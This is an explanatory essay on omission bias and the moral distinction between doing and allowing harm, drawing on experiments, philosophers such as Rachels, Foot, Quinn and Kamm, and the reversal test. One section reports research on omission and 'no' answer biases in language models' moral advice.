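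The swaps are good evidence that people can keep what they have even without loss aversion. They don't show whether inaction or the status quo is responsible, because keeping the coin or the bill requires no action and also preserves the status quo. To separate the two, an experimenter could announce that the bills will be swapped unless the owner objects. The 1992 results suggest that most people would allow the swap. Gal's theory may predict the same, since a footnote counts rejecting a default as a way to "alter the status-quo". If so, his law of inertia is as much about inaction as about the status quo.

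His experiment on gambling has the same ambiguity. Fewer than 2% of 133 students would accept an even chance of winning or losing $100. But when they had to divide $100 between a safe investment and one that would either double their money or lose it, nearly 80% put at least some into the gamble. Gal points out that only the first question had a status quo, but it was also the only one that a student could answer by doing nothing.

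Gal and Rucker accept that a preference for inaction is compatible with loss aversion if people measure losses against the outcome of doing nothing. That version of loss aversion did best in the 1994 experiments. In *Bringing (Contingent) Loss Aversion Down to Earth*, Simonson and Kivetz (2018) thought that Gal and Rucker had overstated their case against loss aversion, but agreed that it is less universal than researchers had assumed and that status quo bias is weak evidence for it.

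### Language models

Researchers have also tested language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, for omission bias. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared models with 285 Americans and found that the models endorsed inaction in moral dilemmas more often than people did. The models were GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct, according to Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*. In a second study, most models, unlike people, were also biased towards answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, tested 13 models with 218 pairs of questions that work like the 1992 stories. In one pair, a friend will put an injured deer out of its misery if asked to in one version, and unless stopped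 in the other. The models' rates of choosing inaction both times ranged from 6% of pairs for GPT-4o to 55% for Gemma-3-12B, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 18%. Lee and colleagues selected contentious dilemmas, so these rates are higher than they would be for typical ones. Inaction also always meant answering "no", so a tendency to give that answer could account for some of the effect. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, found that the form of the question still affected answers in ten models, including the newer Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Luna, and that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a strong tendency to answer "no" when it did not reason first.

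## Is it ever right to treat acts and omissions differently?

Someone can think a harmful act is no worse than an equally harmful omission and still want children to learn "do no harm" or courts to punish acts more heavily. So it helps to ask separately whether the distinction matters in itself, whether it makes a good working rule, and whether the law should follow it.

If the difference between doing and allowing harm does not matter in itself, then according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, nobody should object to a lethal injection when a doctor is permitted to let the patient die. It would also follow that there should be an outcry about the millions of children whom richer people allow to die of malnutrition and measles.

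### Two drownings

In 1975 the philosopher James Rachels compared two matched cases. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Rachels thought that Smith had behaved no worse than Jones, and concluded that killing is not in itself worse than letting die, so if most killings are worse, something else about them must explain it. In a companion article, *Killing and Starving to Death* (1979), Rachels called this equivalence "a radical idea" because it conflicts with some unreflective moral beliefs.

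Some philosophers deny that the two men are morally equivalent. Frances Kamm imagines that killing one of them could bring the boy back to life. She thinks it would be permissible to kill Smith but not Jones. Scott Hill objects that Jones could choose between killing and letting die, while Smith could not. Hill adds a third man, who finds his cousin drowning and kills him anyway, and judges this man worse than Smith or Jones. Not everyone will share these reactions, and they are less immediate than the one Rachels relied on.

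Shelly Kagan's 1988 objection applies however people react to Smith and Jones. To draw a general conclusion from one pair of cases, Rachels has to assume that if a factor matters at all, it makes a difference in every pair that varies only in that factor. Kagan traces this to a further assumption, that an act's moral status is the sum of separate contributions from each of its features. But features may combine in other ways. *The Significance of Value Additivity* gives the example of a knife and fork, which are very useful together and much less so apart. And if someone found an equally well-matched pair in which killing seemed far worse than letting die, the same reasoning would prove both that killing is worse and that it is not.

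Spranca and colleagues cite Kagan's paper alongside defences of the distinction, but his argument is equally a problem for anyone who tries to prove from a single pair of cases that killing is worse than letting die. Kagan went on to criticise the distinction in 1989. His argument also limits what the tennis story can show about people's principles. A student who rates John's silence and his recommendation as equally immoral can still think, without contradiction, that acts are worse in other cases.

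Warren Quinn took a different approach in 1989, distinguishing how hard something is to justify from how much blame it deserves when it is unjustified. The police need less justification than an ordinary citizen to enter someone's home without permission, yet an unjustified break-in by the police is, if anything, worse. Similarly, killing might need a much stronger justification than letting die, even though Smith and Jones, who have no justification, are equally bad.

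John and Ellen have no justification either, so Quinn's view gives little support to the students who judged their silence more leniently. It is more relevant to the medical and vaccine questions, where there is a good reason to act and people must decide whether that reason is good enough.

### What divides an act from an omission

Jonathan Bennett argued that the distinction between acts and omissions loses its moral appeal once philosophers define it exactly. On his account, a person's conduct is positively relevant to an outcome, which is roughly what people mean by "doing" it, if most of the other things the person could have done would have avoided it. Someone who pours salt on a slug kills it, because almost anything else they could have done would have left it alive. Someone who fails to move a slug out of the path of a car lets it die, because most of the other things they could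 have done would also have ended in its death. Similarly, John has only a few ways to talk Ivan into the house dressing but a great many ways not to warn him.

It is hard to see why the number of ways should matter morally. Bennett thought it seemed to matter because the harm people do is usually easier to avoid than the harm they allow. When both are equally easy to avoid, he saw no moral difference between them.

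The usual objection is that Bennett has described the wrong distinction. Suppose Henry keeps still, and dust settles on a circuit and sets off a bomb that kills Bill. Any movement by Henry would have prevented this. Bennett has to count Henry's stillness as positive, though most people would say that Henry lets Bill die. Bennett replied with the example of a man who finds himself sitting on someone's chest and stays there until she suffocates. The man does seem to kill her by keeping still.

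The experiments give some support to Bennett's critics. In one, up to a third of people rated two endings differently when only the number of ways to bring about the outcome varied. In the next, where people were asked directly about the number of ways, only one person in 20 saw a moral difference in either of two such comparisons. If people aren't thinking about the number of ways when they distinguish acts from omissions, they could still be right to distinguish them even if that number is morally irrelevant.

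Peter Singer and R. M. Hare reached Bennett's conclusion more directly. As utilitarians, they judged decisions by their intended consequences, which leaves no basis for the distinction between acts and omissions. Jeff McMahan expressed a similar doubt in *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid* (1993). When killing one person would save two, he found it hard to believe that how someone acts on a single occasion could matter more than a whole life.

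In *Do no harm*, Baron (1996) tried to argue for the utilitarian view without assuming it. He treats morality as the advice people give each other about what to do. He argues that people have good reason to follow advice that comes from concern for what everyone affected wants, and little reason to follow advice that merely expresses the adviser's tastes. Such concern favours whatever best satisfies people's wishes, whether that is an act or an omission. On this view, an official who blocks a vaccine that would leave fewer people ill, because of a personal rule against causing harm, is imposing that rule on people to their detriment.

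Baron's argument is weakest at its starting point. He sets moral intuitions aside because he thinks they are biased and keeps only a concern for outcomes, so his conclusion that only outcomes count is unsurprising. Many people also want a guarantee that others will not injure them, even when doing so would produce a better outcome overall. Baron can count that wish among the consequences, but then his advice may include some firm rules against doing harm.

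### Rights against interference

A guarantee against interference is central to the best-known defences of the distinction. Philippa Foot held that rights against interference are generally stronger than rights to help, so harming someone needs a stronger justification than withholding aid. In her account, people do harm when they start a harmful sequence of events or keep one going, and allow harm when they remove an obstacle to such a sequence or fail to stop it.

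This distinction between doing and allowing differs slightly from the one between acts and omissions. In Foot's example, an actor does something by omission when he spoils a performance by not turning up. Conversely, a donor who phones to cancel a payment may allow a child to starve through an act, though philosophers disagree about such cases. The difference could matter for the soldier who blocks the antenna by standing still. Someone who follows Foot might say that this soldier's body stops the message, so he does something that the soldier with the badly aimed antenna only allows.

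Quinn tried to explain why rights against interference should be stronger. He argued that if a man could be injured or killed "whenever others stand to gain more than he stands to lose", his wishes would never settle what happened to him, and his body would in effect belong to the community. Frances Howard-Snyder, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry with Fiona Woollard and Charlotte Unruh, replied that other divisions would also give him some say. Morality could, for example, protect only the upper half of his body. She objected that Quinn had not shown what is special about protection from harm.

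Woollard's answer, developed in a 2015 book, is that a body or possession belongs to someone only if others may not impose on it, whether physically by doing harm or by demanding its use. A duty to prevent harm amounts to such a demand, so ownership requires both a rule against doing harm and some freedom to allow it. Kamm adds that someone who is left to die loses only the life he would have had with the other person's help, whereas a murder victim loses a life he had independently of the killer.

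These accounts help explain why a stranger may refuse to give up a kidney, since saving the patient would mean using the stranger's body. They do less to justify John's silence, since he could have protected Ivan just by telling him about the cayenne pepper.

Kamm also offers a case in which neither option saves more lives. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander could turn it towards five others. If doing harm were morally equivalent to allowing it, the bystander could choose either, but Kamm thinks the bystander clearly must leave the trolley alone. A utilitarian might agree, because turning it brings no benefit and some risk of a mistake. Researchers would record the bystander's reluctance as omission bias in a choice between equal risks, but most people would probably not call it an error.

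### A rule that usually works

The distinction is much easier to defend as a rule of thumb. As Spranca and colleagues accept, harmful acts usually involve more knowledge and worse intentions than omissions. Harmful acts also tend to take more effort, which is a sign of intention. When people know that others may not step in, they look after themselves, which is sometimes the most efficient way to prevent harm.

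Duties to act also have no natural limit. People can obey a rule never to kill by doing nothing, but a rule to save everyone they could would leave them no time for anything else. Baron and Ritov (2009), in *Protected Values and Omission Bias as Deontological Judgments*, use this to explain why people seldom hold absolute rules against omissions, because such rules "could create infinite obligations". They were studying protected values, which people refuse to trade off against anything else. In three experiments, Ritov and Baron (1999), in *Protected values and omission bias*, found that such values go with a stronger omission bias.

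The link between protected values and omission bias may depend on the subject. Tanner and Medin (2004), in *Protected Values*, asked about environmental problems and found that people with protected values more often felt obliged to act than forbidden to act, and showed no omission bias. This is compatible with the worry that a general duty to help would have no limit, because an obligation to protect a particular forest is limited. That worry supports limiting how much people must do for others, but it doesn't justify failing to warn someone when doing so would require no sacrifice.

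Baron gives another reason for treating acts and omissions differently, one that a utilitarian can accept. Societies assign decisions to particular people, and outsiders who intervene weaken that arrangement even when they do good. A doctor who overrides a competent patient's refusal may cure that patient but leave other patients with less control over their treatment. So omissions out of respect for someone else's authority have a benefit that harmful acts usually lack. But Baron weighs the damage from intervening against the good it does. He thinks parents' authority over their children is no reason to let them beat the children, and that a habit of not interfering can lead to callousness.

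Spranca and colleagues object to people applying the rule where the reasons for it are missing. John, for example, knows about the allergy and wants Ivan to fall ill, so ignorance and innocent motives cannot excuse his silence. Spranca and colleagues compare this mistake to that of a pupil who learns that the area of a parallelogram is base times height and then uses the formula on a trapezoid. They also suspect that the rule survives partly because it is convenient, since people who hold themselves responsible only for what they do can ignore much suffering that they could easily relieve.

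Yet they concede that people might make better moral judgments overall by following the distinction consistently than by judging each case afresh, though they think this unlikely and can't say why it would be so. One possible reason is that people deciding for themselves, unlike readers of a story, have to guess the facts and may guess in their own favour. Someone who breaks the rule only when harm seems justified will sometimes be wrong about the harm, while someone who never breaks it will pass up some acts that would have helped. Which mistake does more harm is an empirical question, but experiments in which the researcher supplies the probabilities can't answer it.

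### What courts can know

Judges have more reason than readers of a story to distinguish acts from omissions, because they must infer what the defendant was thinking. Recommending a harmful food is better evidence of malice than staying silent while someone eats it. Spranca and colleagues noted in 1991 that very few states and countries had "bad Samaritan" laws, which let prosecutors charge someone for failing to help. They also thought the distinction might be legitimate in law or medical codes even where intentions are the same.

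The law does impose some duties to act. Baron points out that a patient can sue their own doctor for ignoring an alarming blood test, but not another doctor who happened to see the result on a desk. The patient's own doctor made a kind of promise by taking them on. Most such duties come from promises, contracts or roles, so people can know in advance what they have to do and for whom.

All of this can hold even if acts are no worse in themselves than omissions. A legislator who agrees with Rachels about the drownings could still oppose a general duty to rescue, because courts would struggle to decide who had known enough and been close enough to help. The legislator might also support a narrow duty to give an easy warning. For the same reason, the students who awarded Ivan more compensation after John's recommendation may have been following a sensible legal convention, even though the story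 left no doubt about what John knew.

### The charge of bias

Baron and Ritov define a bias as something that keeps people from achieving their goals. This definition is easier to apply to the pension choice than to the tennis story, where it is unclear which goal a student fails to achieve by judging John's silence leniently. Spranca and colleagues say they call this leniency a bias because they take the arguments of Bennett, Singer and Hare to show that the acts and omissions in their stories are morally equivalent. Someone who rejects those arguments can accept all the results without calling the leniency a bias.

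Whether rejecting a beneficial policy is a mistake can depend on a person's goals. In a survey that Baron describes, 39% of people said they would vote for a 100% tax on gasoline to counter global warming. Of the others, 48% thought the tax would do more good than harm. Rejecting it seems like a mistake if they cared only about total benefit, but 85% of this group objected that the tax was unfair, and 75% that it would harm some people. If they also care about fairness, their choice may have been consistent with their goals.

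People's judgments also vary in a way that a general dislike of acting would not predict. Across the scenarios Baron reviews, the share of people who show the bias ranges from zero, when someone helped to plan a crime and then failed to prevent it, to over 90%, when the only way to save three prisoners was to shoot another. Baron takes this variation as a sign that omission bias is not a necessary part of morality. A follower of Quinn would point out that the shooting is the clearest case of harming one person to save others, and would expect most people to refuse to shoot.

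Another objection to the distinction concerns where the intuition comes from. Most students who judged John's silence more leniently said he had caused less of the harm. Spranca and colleagues reply that what matters is whether the outcome depended on John's choice, which it did in both endings. But the finding only describes what people respond to. To show that they are wrong, a critic must also show that this kind of causation has no moral weight, and Foot and Woollard think it has some.

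Some versions of the causal idea fail. Many participants excused people for harm that would have happened without them. Howard-Snyder imagines an SS officer who tortures a prisoner to death, knowing that a colleague would have done it if he had stayed at home. The victim would have died anyway, but that doesn't excuse the officer. The causal idea also risks being circular. Fiery Cushman and colleagues reported in 2008 that people's moral disapproval affects whether they describe someone as doing or allowing harm. If people say that John caused the illness partly because they already condemn him, his causal role can't be their independent reason for condemning him.

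Critics have also traced the intuition to loss aversion. In an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky, people chose between programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the outcomes were worded as lives saved, 72% preferred saving 200 for certain to gambling on saving everyone, but only 22% chose the same certain outcome when it was worded as deaths. Perhaps killing seems worse than letting die only because people see killing as a loss and letting die as a missed gain.

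Kamm answers with the case of a driver taking five healthy people to hospital for an antivenom before a plague of snakes reaches the town. The driver can arrive in time only by running over someone who is blocking the road. All six people stand to lose lives they now have, and it still seems wrong to drive on. So loss aversion can't be the whole explanation, though it may well distort judgments in less clear-cut cases. Camilla Colombo, another philosopher, regards the distinction as a useful guide to who is especially responsible for harm. She considers it reliable in ordinary cases but less so in strange or vaguely described ones, and many of the cases in this debate are both.

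### One child, two risks

The standard defence of the distinction does not fit a parent's decision about whether to vaccinate a child against flu well. Quinn and Woollard want to protect people from harm that others inflict for somebody else's benefit. But the child who might die from the vaccine is the same child who might die from the flu, so a parent who vaccinates when the vaccine is the safer option is not sacrificing the child for anyone else.

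A young child can't consent, so the parent has to ask what would be best for the child or what the child would want. According to Baron, people's reluctance to vaccinate largely disappeared when researchers asked them to consider the wishes of those affected.

A defender of the distinction could point out that the vaccine might kill a child who would never have died of flu. In Kamm's terms, that child loses a life that did not depend on the parent's help. But parents can't know in advance whether this will happen to their child, so they have to choose on the odds. Unruh argued, in a debate about the distant effects of everyday acts, that the rule against doing harm depends on whether an act raises anyone's risk as judged beforehand. Vaccination adds one risk but lowers the child's overall chance of dying, so it is hard to see whom the rule would protect.

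The choice is harder for a health official, because among thousands of children the vaccine will kill some who would have lived and save others who would have died. Many people in Baron's studies would not recommend a vaccine that greatly reduced deaths in one group but slightly raised them in another of equal size. They were more favourable when the vaccine affected both groups equally, though the overall improvement was the same. This looks like concern about harming some people to help others, which is a recognisable moral view. However, the participants knew that no test could show who belonged to which group. As far as anyone could tell, the vaccine still lowered each person's own risk, which weakens the objection.

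A parent could still hold that they must never kill their child, whatever the odds. That rule concerns the parent's own conduct, and following it leaves the child more likely to die. The philosopher Ingmar Persson calls it "moral self-indulgence" to care specially about one's own violations of people's rights rather than everyone's. The criticism seems apt when the rule is supposed to protect someone who would be safer without it.

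### The reversal test

*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) proposes a way to detect status quo bias in moral arguments. Suppose a safe treatment would make people more intelligent, and many people think its overall consequences would be bad. Bostrom and Ord ask whether it would then be good to make people slightly less intelligent. Someone who rejects both changes is claiming that the present level is better than anything just above or below it. Few points on a scale can be such peaks, so that person needs to explain why the present level is one. If they can't, it is reasonable to suspect status quo bias.

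People often have a reason to keep the status quo even if they don't think it is ideal. The United States, for example, might keep feet and inches because switching to metric would cost too much. To address such reasons, Bostrom and Ord devised a double reversal test, in which keeping the status quo requires action.

Bostrom and Ord imagine that a chemical that causes mild brain damage gets into the water supply and cannot be removed. A gene therapy would permanently raise intelligence by just enough to make up for the damage, and most people would use it. Years later, the chemical is about to disappear, and everyone will become more intelligent than before unless someone intervenes. Hardly anyone would poison the water again to prevent this. Bostrom and Ord argue that if it is good to let intelligence rise in this way, it should also be good to raise it by the same amount where there was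 never any poison. Worries about risk or the difficulty of adjusting should already have affected the decision not to poison the water again.

The test separates two meanings of the status quo: the present level of intelligence and whatever will happen if nobody intervenes. It does not remove omission bias, because letting the chemical disappear requires no action, while giving the treatment to a healthy population does. Someone might therefore accept the rise in intelligence but refuse the treatment because they are reluctant to act, even if they have no attachment to the present level. Bostrom and Ord draw a conclusion only about consequences and acknowledge that "the distinction between acting and allowing" may make the two situations different.

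A person can also pass the test and still show omission bias. Suppose a parent won't request a vaccine that would make their child safer, but wouldn't object if the school vaccinated every child automatically. The parent is not defending the status quo, since they would let it change, and they may accept that the child is better off vaccinated. They only want someone else to make the choice. Whether that is an error depends on whether a parent can justify accepting a higher risk of their child's death to avoid having a part in causing it. A test of how people judge consequences can't settle that question.
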